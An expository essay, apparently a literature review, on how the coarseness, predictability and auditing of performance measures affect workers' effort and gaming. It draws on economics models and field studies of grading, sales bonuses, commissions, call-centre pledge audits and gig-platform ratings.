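In these models, ignoring most differences in reviews makes sense because punishing an honest worker is wasteful and firms can make only limited promises. The models don't include workers who flatter the supervisor. A worker close to dismissal would have a strong reason to flatter, just as a seller close to a cutoff has to fake a sale.

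### The cost of judging finely

Detailed performance information costs money to collect and interpret, but the informativeness principle treats it as free. In *Optimal Incentive Contract with Costly and Flexible Monitoring*, Li and Yang (2016) model an employer who can sort results into any number of grades but pays more for finer ones. The employer saves money by merging some results, and loses least by merging those that are about equally good evidence of effort. Li and Yang use this to explain why firms reduce several reviews of an employee to "satisfactory" or "outstanding", and why schools give letter grades.

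The earlier seller expects to sell 100 units by working hard and 84 by loafing, with a standard deviation of 8. Totals of 99 and 101 are both good evidence of effort, so they belong in the same grade. A cutoff at 100 would separate them, but both pass a cutoff at 92, the total that is equally likely from hard work and loafing. A hard worker passes that cutoff 84 per cent of the time and a loafer 16 per cent. A well-placed cutoff can therefore preserve much of the useful information, as long as sellers don't fake their totals to pass it.

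Georgiadis and Szentes find conditions under which two levels of pay are best. In their model, an employer watches a worker's results arrive and pays for every extra moment of watching. Suppose a manager checks a worker's recorded phone calls one at a time, adding a point for each good call and subtracting one for each bad call. At the level of effort the firm wants, half the calls are good. The manager could stop as soon as the score reaches plus three or minus three, which takes nine calls on average. Only two final scores are possible, so the firm needs only a base wage and a bonus.

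If the manager always had to check exactly nine calls, the final score could take 10 values, and the best contract would generally pay a different amount for each. The result therefore depends on the employer being free to stop once the evidence is clear. It also requires the worker to dislike risk enough. Otherwise, the employer can approach the ideal outcome by offering ever larger bonuses with ever smaller chances of winning them.

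Such lottery-like bonuses resemble a reversed version of the Mirrlees scheme, which threatens an enormous penalty for a very unlikely failure. Georgiadis and Szentes rule out the Mirrlees scheme by assuming a minimum wage. Gibbons points out that the scheme would give workers no reason to continue once they had passed the cutoff. With a cutoff at 60, a seller on course for 100 units would reach it after about seven months. The scheme would also tempt the few sellers who fall short to cheat, because they would do almost anything to get the missing units.

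Workers' dislike of losses gives employers another reason to use only two levels of pay. Herweg, Müller and Weinschenk (2010), in *Binary Payment Schemes*, model a worker who compares actual pay with what it might have been and feels a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Suppose losses count double and the worker has an even chance of a 100-dollar bonus. Winning feels like a gain of 50 dollars, because the worker half expected to win, and losing feels like a loss of 50, which counts as 100. These average to a loss of 25 dollars, so a chance with an expected value of 50 dollars is worth only 25 to the worker.

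Each further step in the pay scale adds another possible disappointment of this kind. Some steps give more incentive than others for the same amount of disappointment, so the employer does best to use only the most effective one. The best contract therefore pays a single bonus, even when many results are possible. This holds when uncertain pay bothers the worker mainly because of loss aversion rather than ordinary risk aversion.

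All these arguments are about how much an employer must pay to get effort. None of the models includes a worker who can falsify results, so they can't show whether a two-level scheme would reduce cheating.

### Grades and status

Coarse grades can also make people work harder when they care about their rank. In *Grading Exams*, Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010) studied students who want to finish ahead of their classmates. If abilities differ widely, exact marks may give nobody a reason to work, because the strong students will finish ahead of the weak ones anyway.

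Suppose a class has two students. The strong one scores between 80 and 100 by working and between 60 and 80 by shirking. The weak one scores between 40 and 60 by working and between 20 and 40 by shirking. All marks within each range are equally likely. Each student gets one point of status for finishing ahead, zero for a tie and minus one for finishing behind. If the other student works, the gains from working are:

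| Marks the teacher reports | Strong student's gain | Weak student's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Exact marks | 0 | 0 |
| Pass or fail, cutoff at 50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pass or fail, cutoff at 90 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B or C, cutoffs at 90 and 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With letter grades, the weak student can sometimes earn a B and tie with the strong one. The strong student can avoid a tie by earning an A. Two cutoffs therefore motivate both students, while one cutoff motivates only one and exact marks motivate neither.

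Dubey and Geanakoplos proved that coarse grades of this kind are always best when abilities are far enough apart and the cutoffs are absolute marks. The best scheme gives fewer As than there are strong students, so that even strong students have a reason to work. When students' scores are independent, fixed cutoffs do better than grading on a curve.

The letter grades in the example also create a reason to cheat. With exact marks, a weak student on 45 would have to steal at least 15 marks to catch a strong student who had shirked, and at least 35 to catch one who had worked. With letter grades, stealing five marks turns a C into a B. Letter grades make cheating worthwhile for the weak student for the same reason they make honest work worthwhile, so the example suggests that coarse measures can encourage effort but gives no reason to expect less gaming.

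Coarse grades don't always produce more effort, either. Their effect depends on who is competing and what they value. *Contests for Status* (Moldovanu, Sela and Shi, 2007) models a contest in which an organiser divides competitors into ranked classes, and each competitor cares about how many people are in higher and lower classes. To get the most effort, the organiser should always put just one person in the top class. For many common spreads of ability, in which exceptional talent is rare, everyone should have a separate rank. When exceptional talent is more common, merging some ranks helps. If status comes only from the size of people's money prizes, the best scheme has just two classes.

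### Small differences that reflect bias

A fine scale can also record differences that have nothing to do with performance. Franklin's *Racial earning gap in gig work eliminated through new rating system* describes a 2025 *Nature* study by Botelho, Jun, Humes and DeCelles. They used data on 100,759 jobs and 69,971 customer ratings from an online platform in the United States and Canada that connects customers with people who do home repairs and similar jobs.

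At first, customers rated workers from one to five stars. White workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72. According to Customer Experience Dive, white workers received the top rating 86.9 per cent of the time and non-white workers 83.4 per cent. The platform used the ratings to calculate pay, and non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned.

The platform then replaced the stars with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, without announcing the change, and the racial gap in income disappeared. White workers now received a positive rating 95.9 per cent of the time and non-white workers 95.4 per cent, according to *How Different Rating Systems Affect the Racial Earning Gap in Gig Work* in The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education. The gap in top ratings shrank from 3.5 percentage points to half a point.

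The sudden switch makes it less likely that something else closed the gap. But the platform changed the question as well as the number of levels. The thumbs question asked whether the customer would use the worker again. A customer who thinks four stars is a good score and one who thinks it is a complaint may both say yes to that question.

Online experiments help to separate these explanations. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* reports that people who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality rated non-white workers lower on the five-star scale, and that the thumbs scale reduced this effect. But ratings of non-white workers also improved when the researchers kept the five stars and told people to focus only on whether the work was good or bad. So at least part of the benefit seems to come from asking customers a clear question, which doesn't require a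 coarse scale.

Platforms lose less detail by switching to a coarser scale than the number of levels suggests. About 85 per cent of customers gave five stars, so the old scale rarely separated good workers from very good ones. Where a platform needs more detail, the researchers suggest asking several yes-or-no questions about well-defined parts of the job. Adding up the answers would give a finer score, while each answer would leave less room for bias.

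This argument is about raters' errors. The study covered only male workers and did not test whether workers game one scale less than the other. The argument is still relevant to gaming wherever people can exploit a rater's errors, as with reward models that give different scores to equally good outputs.

### Keeping the scale but responding to it less

An employer who distrusts small differences can also keep the fine scale and give it less weight, which is Holmström's remedy for manipulation. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2022) applies this idea to someone who wants accurate information rather than more effort. The more a decision depends on data, the more people manipulate the data and the less informative it becomes.

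Suppose a firm uses reported sales to estimate each seller's real sales, which have a standard deviation of 10 units. If the firm took every report at face value, sellers would exaggerate by different amounts, also with a standard deviation of 10 and unrelated to their real sales. If the firm moved its estimate by only half a unit for each reported unit, sellers would exaggerate half as much. If $\beta$ is the firm's response to each reported unit, and the firm corrects for the average exaggeration, the mean squared error of its estimates is

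$$100(1-\beta)^2+100\beta^4$$

The first term is the real variation that the firm ignores, and the second is the exaggeration that gets into its estimates. Taking reports at face value gives a typical error of 10 units, which is no better than ignoring the reports and assuming everyone is average. A response of 0.5 reduces the error to 5.6 units, and the best response, about 0.59, reduces it to 5.4.

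The firm has to commit to this rule. At a response of 0.59, sellers report honestly enough that the firm would be tempted to raise its response to 0.74. Sellers who expected this would exaggerate more. Without commitment, the two sides would settle at a response of about 0.68, with an error of 5.6 units. Frankel and Kartik therefore recommend giving manipulable data less weight than seems warranted.

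Unlike a cutoff, this remedy doesn't make one extra unit worth a great deal to some people. But the model includes only straight-line rules, so a scheme with steps could still be better.

*Test Design Under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) lets the designer of a test choose any set of grades. A producer wants a buyer to accept its products, and can make bad products look good to the test. Suppose 40 of 100 products are good, and the buyer accepts products with a given grade if at least half of them are good. Under an accurate pass/fail test, the producer can disguise 40 bad products as good, as long as disguising them is cheap. The buyer then accepts all 80 products that pass, half of them bad, and is no better off than without the test.

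The best test that Perez-Richet and Skreta found has one failing grade and a continuous range of passing grades. All good products pass, along with some bad ones. As the producer disguises more bad products, every passing grade becomes weaker evidence of quality, and the buyer stops accepting products with the lowest passing grades. These losses offset the producer's gains from falsification, so the producer does equally well at any moderate level of it and has no reason to falsify at all.

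This test is coarse for failures and fine-grained for passes. It gives the buyer at least half the benefit of knowing every product's quality, and a simpler test with three grades also does well. But the result depends on the buyer being able to reject weak passes when falsification becomes common. An employer who has promised 200 dollars for every pass can't reject weak ones, so the result applies more readily to certificates and product ratings than to sales bonuses.

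## The case that unpredictable measures and audits matter more than granularity

A third position is that gaming depends less on the number of levels in a measure than on whether people can predict what will count and whether anyone checks for faking. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus only if they couldn't tell which parts the examiners would test. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* cites his argument, along with a more recent proposal to judge English hospitals less predictably. It also describes how American law schools gamed the published formula that the magazine U.S. News used to rank them. Some cut their full-time intake to raise their median test scores, and some created make-work jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures.

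### Hiding which task will pay more

The paper's model is a version of the multitask problem in which only the worker knows which task is easier. Suppose a school wants its teachers to teach both maths and writing. Half of them find maths easier and half find writing easier, and each unit of teaching in the harder subject takes 25 per cent more effort. A teacher who gives $e_1$ units to the easier subject and $e_2$ to the harder one bears a cost, in dollars, of

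$$\tfrac{1}{2}(e_1+1.25\,e_2)^2$$

The school can't see effort, but it can measure pupils' progress in each subject, which equals the units of teaching plus luck. If it pays 40 dollars for each unit of progress in either subject, every teacher puts 40 units of teaching into the easier subject and none into the other.

The school could pay the teachers who prefer maths 40 dollars a unit for maths and 50 for writing, which would make them equally willing to teach either, but it doesn't know who they are. If it also offers a contract with the two rates swapped for the teachers who prefer writing, each teacher picks the contract meant for the other group, because that one pays 50 dollars for the subject they prefer. Raising the base pay in one contract doesn't help, since the wrong teachers always gain more from that contract than the right ones. The paper proves that no menu of openly stated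 linear contracts can get both groups to teach both subjects.

Now suppose the school announces that it will pay 90 dollars a unit for one subject and nothing for the other, and that it will toss a coin at the end of the year to decide which. A teacher who doesn't mind risk still teaches only the easier subject. A teacher who dislikes risk has a reason to teach both, because someone with equal results in the two subjects earns the same however the coin lands. As long as the teacher does some of each, the gap between the two efforts is

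$$e_1-e_2=\frac{1}{r\beta(1-k)}\ln\frac{\lambda-k}{1-k\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the relative cost of the harder subject (1.25), $\beta$ is the higher rate of pay (90 dollars), $k$ is the lower rate as a share of the higher one (zero in this case) and $r$ measures dislike of risk. The results for three teachers are:

| What the teacher would pay to avoid an even bet of 100 dollars | Units in easier subject | Units in harder subject | Cost to the teacher of the coin's risk |
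|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 dollars | 31.6 | 6.8 | 62 dollars |
| 2.50 dollars | 20.5 | 15.6 | 12 dollars |
| 5.00 dollars | 19.2 | 16.7 | 6 dollars |

The most cautious teacher bears the smallest cost from the coin toss, because balanced teaching makes expected pay similar whichever subject is chosen. But the coin toss also makes ordinary bad luck more expensive, since all the pay now depends on one subject. If luck in each subject is independent and has a standard deviation of 5 units, the teacher in the middle row needs about 51 dollars to accept that risk, compared with 20 dollars under the open contract at 40 dollars a unit. The school has to cover both costs or the teacher will work elsewhere.

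Whether this is worth paying for depends on how much the school values balance. If progress is worth 75 dollars a unit in a teacher's weaker subject and 25 in the stronger one, the middle teacher produces about 1,680 dollars of value under the coin toss and 1,000 under the open contract. The gain of about 680 dollars far exceeds the extra 43 dollars of risk, and no open menu does as well in this example. If progress is worth 50 dollars a unit in both subjects, the open contract produces 2,000 dollars of value and the coin toss about 1,800.

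More generally, the paper finds that opacity beats every open menu in three cases: the employer cares enough about balance and workers' private preferences between tasks are weak, workers strongly dislike risk and the measures are precise, or luck affects both measures in nearly the same way. In the extreme versions of these cases, the employer does almost as well as if it knew each worker's preference. An open contract is better if the employer already knows each worker's preference, if workers barely mind risk, or if their preference for one task outweighs the employer's desire for balance.

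The coin toss is also less sensitive to small differences in difficulty between the subjects. If one subject is only 1 per cent harder than the other, a teacher on equal open rates drops the harder one completely. Under the coin toss, the middle teacher's efforts on the two subjects differ by about a fifth of a unit.

The model allows only linear pay. A complicated enough open contract could give the same incentives at lower cost, but the paper argues that workers would struggle to understand it. Both possible pay formulas use the full range of scores, so the improvement comes entirely from uncertainty about the weights. That uncertainty wouldn't deter a teacher who could falsify both sets of scores.

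### When to announce what a test will cover

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) asked when a school should tell pupils exactly what a high-stakes test will cover. He concluded that the answer depends on how difficult learning and monitoring are, and that pupils who find learning difficult need to be told.

Suppose a test covers 10 of the 50 topics in a course, and knowing a tested topic is worth 20 dollars to a pupil. If the school keeps the topics secret, each has a one in five chance of appearing, so learning it is worth 4 dollars on average. A quick learner, who can learn a topic for 3 dollars of effort, learns all 50, while a slow learner, who needs 6 dollars of effort, learns none. If the school announces the topics, both pupils learn only those 10. When all topics matter equally, secrecy therefore produces more learning only if more than a fifth of the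 class are quick learners.

Secrecy works here even though nobody dislikes risk, because the test can't cover everything and pupils would skip any material they knew wasn't on it. In the coin-toss model, the school can measure both subjects, and secrecy helps only because teachers dislike risk.

Police face a similar choice about how to concentrate limited patrols. Suppose drivers slow down only if they have at least a 20 per cent chance of being stopped, and the police have only enough cars to make it 10 per cent every day. Spreading the cars evenly deters nobody, but if the police double patrols on half the days and tell drivers which days, drivers slow down on those days. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that crackdowns at random times can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimise crime.

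### Civil servants who didn't know their evaluator

de Janvry, He and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, tested unpredictability in an experiment with two provincial governments in China. The provinces employed 3,785 college graduates on two-year contracts as clerks, teachers and nurses in rural townships. Each graduate had two supervisors, a party leader and an administrative leader, but only one of them rated the graduate's work for promotion. A good rating helped the graduate to win a permanent job, which about 40 per cent eventually got. Graduates therefore had a strong reason to please one supervisor in particular, whether by doing his tasks first or by making his tea and collecting his children from school.

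The researchers randomly picked one of each graduate's two supervisors to be the evaluator. In September 2017 they told two-thirds of the graduates who it was. They told the others that each supervisor had an even chance and that the draw would take place at the end of the cycle. They told none of the supervisors. The following June they collected ratings from both supervisors and up to five colleagues in each graduate's office, using the same scales for both groups.

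Each graduate was scored by two supervisors, one of whom was the evaluator. When graduates knew which one, the score a supervisor gave, minus the score the other gave, was 0.31 points higher on a seven-point scale if he was the evaluator than if he wasn't. This difference disappeared when graduates didn't know who the evaluator was.

Keeping the evaluator secret also seems to have improved the graduates' work. Their colleagues, whose opinions had no effect on promotion, rated them 0.22 points higher, which is about the gap between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. The supervisor who wasn't the evaluator raised their scores by a similar amount, while the evaluator's scores hardly changed. Monthly pay, which for some graduates included small bonuses for things like overtime, was 49 yuan (2.3 per cent) higher. Nurses earned 116 yuan more, equivalent to almost six extra night shifts,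 but this estimate is imprecise because the sample had only 193 nurses.

About a quarter of the graduates dropped out of the study, mostly because they or their supervisors changed jobs, but the rates were similar in the two groups. The evidence of favouritism in how graduates chose their tasks is clearer than the evidence of flattery, which de Janvry and colleagues call only suggestive. The experiment therefore supports the claim that uncertainty spreads effort more evenly, but it didn't test whether uncertainty stops people from falsifying results. It also couldn't show how much extra pay new recruits would want for the risk, because these graduates had already taken their jobs.

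### Checking for fakes at a call centre

Audits discourage falsification directly by making it more costly. In the earlier sales example, the commission led to more faking than the bonus when each fake sale cost the seller 6 dollars, but to less when it cost 12. The audit rate can determine that cost. Suppose 2 dollars of it is effort and guilt, and the rest is the risk of a flat 100-dollar penalty if an audit catches the fake. The cost is then 6 dollars if the employer audits 4 per cent of sales and 12 dollars if it audits 10 per cent. So an employer can't tell which plan is safer without knowing how likely it is to catch a fake.

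Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, analysed an experiment that varied audits but not the pay formula. A fundraising company with 16 call centres paid callers a base salary and a bonus for beating a target for pledges, so callers could gain by reporting pledges that nobody had made. To discourage this, the company rang back some donors. Each week it told callers how many bad pledges it had found and deducted them from their pay. Callers knew about the checks but not how often the company made them.

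The company had already cut the checks from 25 per cent of pledges to 10 per cent. During the 14-week experiment, it secretly checked 25 per cent at four centres but passed on only some of the results, so that callers experienced a rate of 0, 2, 5 or 10 per cent. The researchers could therefore measure bad pledges accurately even where callers seemed to face no checks. Neither the callers nor their immediate supervisors knew about the experiment.

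A pledge counted as suspicious if the phone number was disconnected, or if the person denied pledging or had only asked for information. The four centres averaged 1.9 suspicious pledges for every 100 good ones. Compared with a visible audit rate of 25 per cent, a rate of zero added 3.1 suspicious pledges per 100, while rates of 2, 5 and 10 per cent added only 0.6 to 0.8. Even infrequent checks seem to have prevented most of the faking.

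Many callers didn't respond to the change. At the centre that started with no visible checks, 16 of the 39 callers in the researchers' survey had more suspicious pledges in the second week than in the first. Across the four centres, a caller who got away with one suspicious pledge in the first week had about 1.3 more in the second. Over the full 14 weeks, the figure was closer to 0.5. Pledges that donors made and then regretted, which the company put down to bad luck, didn't predict later cheating.

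The company didn't assign callers to centres at random, so differences between the centres' workforces may explain some of the results. But it changed the visible rate at three of the four centres during the experiment, so the researchers could compare each centre with itself over time as well as with the others.

### Fairness and trust

Workers may think it unfair to be judged on criteria they can't foresee. The coin toss and the Chinese experiment partly avoid this, because the employer announces the rules and hides only the outcome of the draw. Workers still have to trust the employer to draw at random. An employer who could choose the pay formula after seeing the results would choose whichever paid less. According to *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, workers who expected this would balance their efforts even more, and the employer would do at least as well as with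 a coin toss. But that model assumes workers care only about money and effort, so it leaves out any resentment they might feel.

The call-centre study suggests that resentful workers cheat more when checks lapse. Before the experiment, the researchers asked callers whether the company cared about them, took advantage of them and was a good place to work. Each suspicious pledge that went unreported led to about 0.9 more suspicious pledges the next week among callers with above-average opinions of the company, and 1.6 more among the rest. An unpredictable scheme that workers thought unfair could therefore increase faking whenever the checks lapsed. The link with callers' opinions is only a correlation, though, and people inclined to cheat may also think worse of their employer.

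Nagin and colleagues think conscience is a more likely explanation for the difference than fear of losing the job. If fear were the reason, callers who thought they would struggle to find an equivalent job should have been more careful, but they responded more strongly to getting away with a bad pledge than callers who expected to find one easily. The researchers suggest that employers should treat workers fairly as well as check on them.

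### When workers learn the pattern

Workers may also discover what the employer is trying to hide. Nagin and colleagues estimate that if the company checked 10 per cent of pledges, a caller who faked four a week would still have a one in four chance of hearing about no bad pledges that week. The chance that three such callers would all hear about none is less than 2 per cent, so by comparing notes they could quickly work out that the company had stopped checking.

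Measures can become less useful in the same way. In the 1980s, the US Department of Labor began judging job-training centres on performance measures. The centres learned to time trainees' graduation dates to improve their results, and the department repeatedly changed the rules about when to record whether a trainee had a job.

Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos (2020), in *Learning to Game the System*, worked out how often an employer should replace a measure. In their model, a job has two tasks, and each available measure is more sensitive to one of them, but nobody knows which. A worker who neglects a task and gets away with it learns where the measure is weak and can exploit this later. Replacing the measure makes that knowledge useless, but each replacement costs money.

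The best policy depends on how much the firm and the worker value their future together, because this limits the bonuses the firm can credibly promise. If they value it highly, the firm can promise enough to keep the worker honest and never needs to change the measure. In an intermediate range, the firm should replace the measure at random, with the same probability in every period, as long as replacement isn't too expensive. If the firm replaced it on a fixed timetable, a worker would gain most from looking for weaknesses just after a change, when any discovery would stay useful longest. A constant chance of replacement removes this extra temptation. The firm replaces the measure before anyone has gamed it, so workers have less reason to look for weaknesses.

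Random replacement can't discourage workers from learning a measure's weaknesses if they learn them by doing the job, whether or not they neglect any part of it. If workers learn mainly this way, Li and colleagues find that the firm should keep each measure for a set time and then replace it, accepting some gaming towards the end.

A replacement measure can cover the same work at a different granularity. Car makers, for example, went from counting defects to weighting them by severity. Investors who suspect managers of manipulating quarterly earnings can judge them on annual results instead. Such a change may help because old tricks stop working, even if the new measure is no harder to game once people have learned it.

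## Evidence from sales bonuses, commissions and piece rates

In the earlier example, either the commission or the bonus could lead to more cheating, depending on what a fake sale cost the seller. Theory alone therefore can't show which plan leads real workers to cheat more. Two studies directly compare pay based on a cutoff with roughly proportional pay. One is a laboratory experiment in which people could lie about their results, and the other follows a drug company that switched its sales force from bonuses to commissions.

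### False claims in an anagram game

Cadsby, Song and Tapon (2010), in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, gave 158 Canadian business students seven rounds of an anagram game. In each round the students had one minute to make as many words as they could from a set of letters. One group earned a piece rate of 40 cents a word. Another earned $3.60 for each round in which they made at least nine words, the same amount the piece rate paid for nine words. A third group competed in a tournament that paid $3.60 a round to roughly the top 15 per cent.

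Afterwards, another student marked each workbook against a word list. The players could overrule the marking before they wrote down their totals, put their anonymous workbooks in a sealed box and collected their money. Nobody checked the totals before paying. The researchers could later compare claimed totals with actual output because an unpaid extra round gave each player a different set of letters, which linked each workbook to its record sheet.

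| | Piece rate | Target of nine words | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct words per person | 41.6 | 43.8 | 42.4 |
| False words claimed per person | 1.5 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Rounds with a false claim, per person | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| People who made at least one false claim | 33% | 54% | 32% |

The differences in output could easily be due to chance, but the target group made significantly more false claims than either of the others. When players overclaimed, they added a similar number of words on average, about 2.5 under the piece rate and 2.7 under the target. The target therefore increased overclaiming by leading more people to cheat, and to cheat more often.

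Under the target, players close to nine words were the most likely to lie, and each word closer multiplied the odds of cheating by about 4.4. Under the piece rate, a single player made 38 of the group's 79 false claims (48 per cent), whereas the biggest cheat under the target made 13 per cent of that group's. Once a player has passed a cutoff, further lies earn nothing, but under a piece rate each one earns more money.

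Cadsby and colleagues explain this with a model of guilt. If small lies cause little guilt and large ones cause a lot, a target produces more cheating than a piece rate, because a small lie can win the whole bonus. If the first lie causes most of the guilt and further lies add little, a piece rate can produce more. Most of the students seem to have been the first type, and the player with 38 false words looks like the second.

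Some of the false claims were probably honest mistakes. Even when players overruled a correct marker, about a quarter of the extra words they claimed under the target earned them nothing. If we count only claims that paid, and only rounds in which a player could gain by cheating, the target group claimed 0.50 false words a round and the piece-rate group 0.18. That difference is just short of statistical significance by the usual standard.

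The two schemes differed in more than the number of pay levels. Under the target, a player with eight words could gain 3.60 dollars by inventing a ninth, compared with 40 cents under the piece rate. Honest work also paid much less under the target. In a pilot, about 15 per cent of performances reached nine words. At that rate, an honest player would have earned about 3.80 dollars over the seven rounds, compared with about 16.60 on the piece rate. Cadsby and colleagues suggest that someone who works hard and just misses a target may think the scheme unfair and use that to justify cheating. A more generous target might have led to less cheating of this kind, though they note that a bigger bonus would also make lying more tempting.

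Each scheme had only one session, so something peculiar to a session could have affected the results. The players also faced no audits. Cadsby and colleagues think the best audit would depend on the scheme. An employer who pays a piece rate can concentrate on unusually large claims. But people who cheat to reach a target have no reason to report much more than the target, so an employer who rewards reaching one would have to check a random sample of everyone who says they did.

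### A drug company's switch to commissions

*Bonuses Versus Commissions* (Kishore, Rao and colleagues, 2013) studied 458 sales territories of a large drug company in an emerging economy, for 18 months before and 18 months after the researchers persuaded the company to change how it paid its salespeople. Under the old plan, a territory's sales group earned a bonus of about 2.5 per cent of its quarterly quota if it reached the quota, and nothing extra for selling more. From October 2008, the group earned a commission of 8.33 per cent on sales above a lower quota, initially 70 per cent of what the old quota would have been.

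Suppose the old quota was 100,000 dollars in sales and the bonus plan paid 2,500 dollars for reaching it. The commission plan that replaced it would start paying at 70,000 dollars in sales, reach the same 2,500 dollars at 100,000, and keep rising after that. The commission plan therefore removed the jump in pay at the quota and the cap above it but, like the bonus plan, paid nothing extra for low sales.

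#### Sales

Kishore and colleagues estimate that the commission plan raised sales per person by 24 per cent. The gain was about 42 per cent in the weakest territories and 15 to 20 per cent in the strong ones. Only 14 per cent of salespeople met their quarterly quota under the bonus plan, so many of the others probably saw little point in trying. 60 per cent met the lower quota set under the commission plan.

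The estimate of 24 per cent depends heavily on the statistical model. Without any adjustment, average quarterly sales per person rose by only about 10 per cent, in a market that had been growing at double-digit rates. Every territory switched at the same time, so the researchers had no comparison group and can't rule out that something else changed along with the plan. The company also paid more than twice as much in incentives per person, so part of the gain may have come from stronger incentives rather than from removing the jump.

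#### Timing

Kishore and colleagues tested whether groups moved sales between quarters by comparing the last month of each quarter with the first month of the next. Working harder at the end of a quarter raises sales in that month, but bringing orders forward should also reduce sales in the following month. The table converts their estimates into percentage differences from the middle month of a quarter.

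| Share of quota sold after two months | Bonus: last month | Bonus: next month | Commission: last month | Commission: next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | −34% | +36% | +32% | +5% |
| Two-thirds or more | +16% | +3% | +10% | 0% |
| One-third to two-thirds | +5% | −11% | +5% | 0% |
| Less than one-third | −27% | +18% | −17% | +8% |

Under the bonus plan, groups that had already met the quota sold a third less in the last month and a third more in the following month, which suggests they were saving orders for the next bonus. Groups with no realistic chance of the bonus did something similar. Groups that could still earn it with extra effort seem to have brought orders forward. Under the commission plan, groups that had met the quota sold more in the last month, with no dip afterwards, and the researchers found only weak signs that any group shifted the timing of its orders.

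The large shifts under the bonus plan affected few territories. Across both plans, groups were at one of the two extremes two months into a quarter only about one time in eight.

#### Unrewarded work

The salespeople visited pharmacies, which ordered the drugs, and doctors, who prescribed them. Pharmacists could legally replace the prescribed brand with an equivalent one, so a visit to a doctor had little effect on sales that quarter. The company still believed visits to doctors mattered in the long run and required a minimum of about 7.5 a day.

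After the switch from bonuses to commissions, average visits to doctors, which were not rewarded, fell from 10.1 a day to 7.9, while visits to pharmacies rose from 4.9 to 6.7. But the bonus had protected doctor visits only after groups met the quota, when extra sales no longer earned them anything. These groups made 8.0 doctor visits a day before meeting it, barely more than the minimum, and 13.0 afterwards. Under the commission plan, successful groups cut their doctor visits from 8.5 a day to 6.9 after passing the quota, because each extra sale then earned them money.

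This fits the earlier argument that, in the multitask problem, a coarse bonus weakens the incentive only for people far from the cutoff. The company got more doctor visits under the bonus plan largely because so many salespeople had nothing to gain from another sale. Nobody measured how much the lost visits reduced later sales, so the study can't show which plan was better in the long run.

### Moving deals and cutting prices

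The accounts of whole industries also show signs of this timing problem. *The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality* (Oyer, 1995) found that manufacturers sell more at the end of their financial year, and less at the start, than in the middle, even after allowing for ordinary seasonal changes. In many industries prices also fall towards the year end, but not by enough to explain the whole pattern. In the version published in 1998, the computer industry's sales rose by 5.3 per cent at the end of the year and fell by 6.4 per cent at the start of the next. Rises and falls of similar size suggest that sellers mostly move sales from one year to another.

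Oyer had only company totals and couldn't see the pay plans. Steenburgh (2008), in *Effort or timing*, had both the plans and monthly sales for 2,570 salespeople at a large maker of office equipment. They earned a commission on every sale, a bonus for each quarterly quota they met, a larger bonus for meeting the annual quota and a higher commission rate on sales beyond it. Independent dealers also sold the company's products but had no quarterly or annual cutoffs, so their sales helped to show how much of the pattern came from customers.

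Steenburgh first showed that totals can easily mislead. In a model that included only year-end effects, December sales were about 20 per cent above normal and January sales about 29 per cent below. But sales also rose at the end of the other quarters, so this model set the normal level too high. Once Steenburgh allowed for the quarterly bonuses, December sales were 77 per cent above normal and January sales 31 per cent below. The January dip was then only 41 per cent as large as the December rise.

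Individual sales records pointed even more strongly to extra effort. The average seller brought in about 71,000 dollars in a normal month and about 62,000 dollars more than that in December. The January dip was about 6,000 dollars, a tenth of the December rise and small enough to be due to chance. Steenburgh concluded that the bonuses mainly made people work harder.

That conclusion is weaker for account managers, who sold the company's basic products and made up more than half the sample. Those who had sold at least two-thirds of their annual quota by the end of November had clear January dips. The dip was between about a sixth and just over a quarter of the December rise, depending on how close they were to the quota. Some of this could be rest after a hard month, but it could also be orders they had brought forward.

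Steenburgh thinks customers limited how much salespeople could game the timing of orders. The independent dealers' sales also rose at the end of quarters, which suggests that many customers bought when their own budgets allowed. Sales managers also discussed pending deals with each seller at least once a month, which would have made it hard to hold one back. Kishore and colleagues add that office equipment involves large orders and long negotiations, whereas drug orders are small and easy to reschedule. A cutoff may therefore shift more sales where salespeople can persuade customers to order a few weeks early or late.

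Salespeople can change the timing of even a large sale by offering a low enough price. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a leading business software vendor whose commission rate rose with a salesperson's total sales for the quarter. Salespeople agreed to much lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close a deal, and Larkin estimates that this mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8 per cent of its revenue.

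*Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2007) gives an example of such a pay scale, with a rate of 5 per cent for quarterly sales of 500,000 dollars and 8 per cent for a million. Suppose the rate applies to all of a quarter's sales, and a seller has two deals worth 600,000 dollars each. If the deals close in separate quarters, the seller earns 60,000 dollars in commission. If the seller offers the second customer a 15 per cent discount to sign early, the deals come to 1.11 million dollars in one quarter, and the commission is 88,800 dollars. The seller gains 28,800 dollars, while the firm loses 90,000 dollars in revenue and pays the extra commission.

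The vendor Larkin studied recorded the value of every deal, and even a small deal raised a seller's pay, so the measure wasn't coarse. The problem was that pay rose faster at high totals, which theorists such as Jensen had warned about.

Cutoffs can also draw effort away from other work that the employer measures. *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank, 2020) studied a car maker that set its dealers a monthly target for each of two groups of models, with a separate bonus for each target. The car maker randomly chose 140 of 294 dealerships to receive their bonuses in advance, and took back the bonus for any target they missed. The amounts were unchanged, but the company hoped dealers would work harder to avoid losing money they already had.

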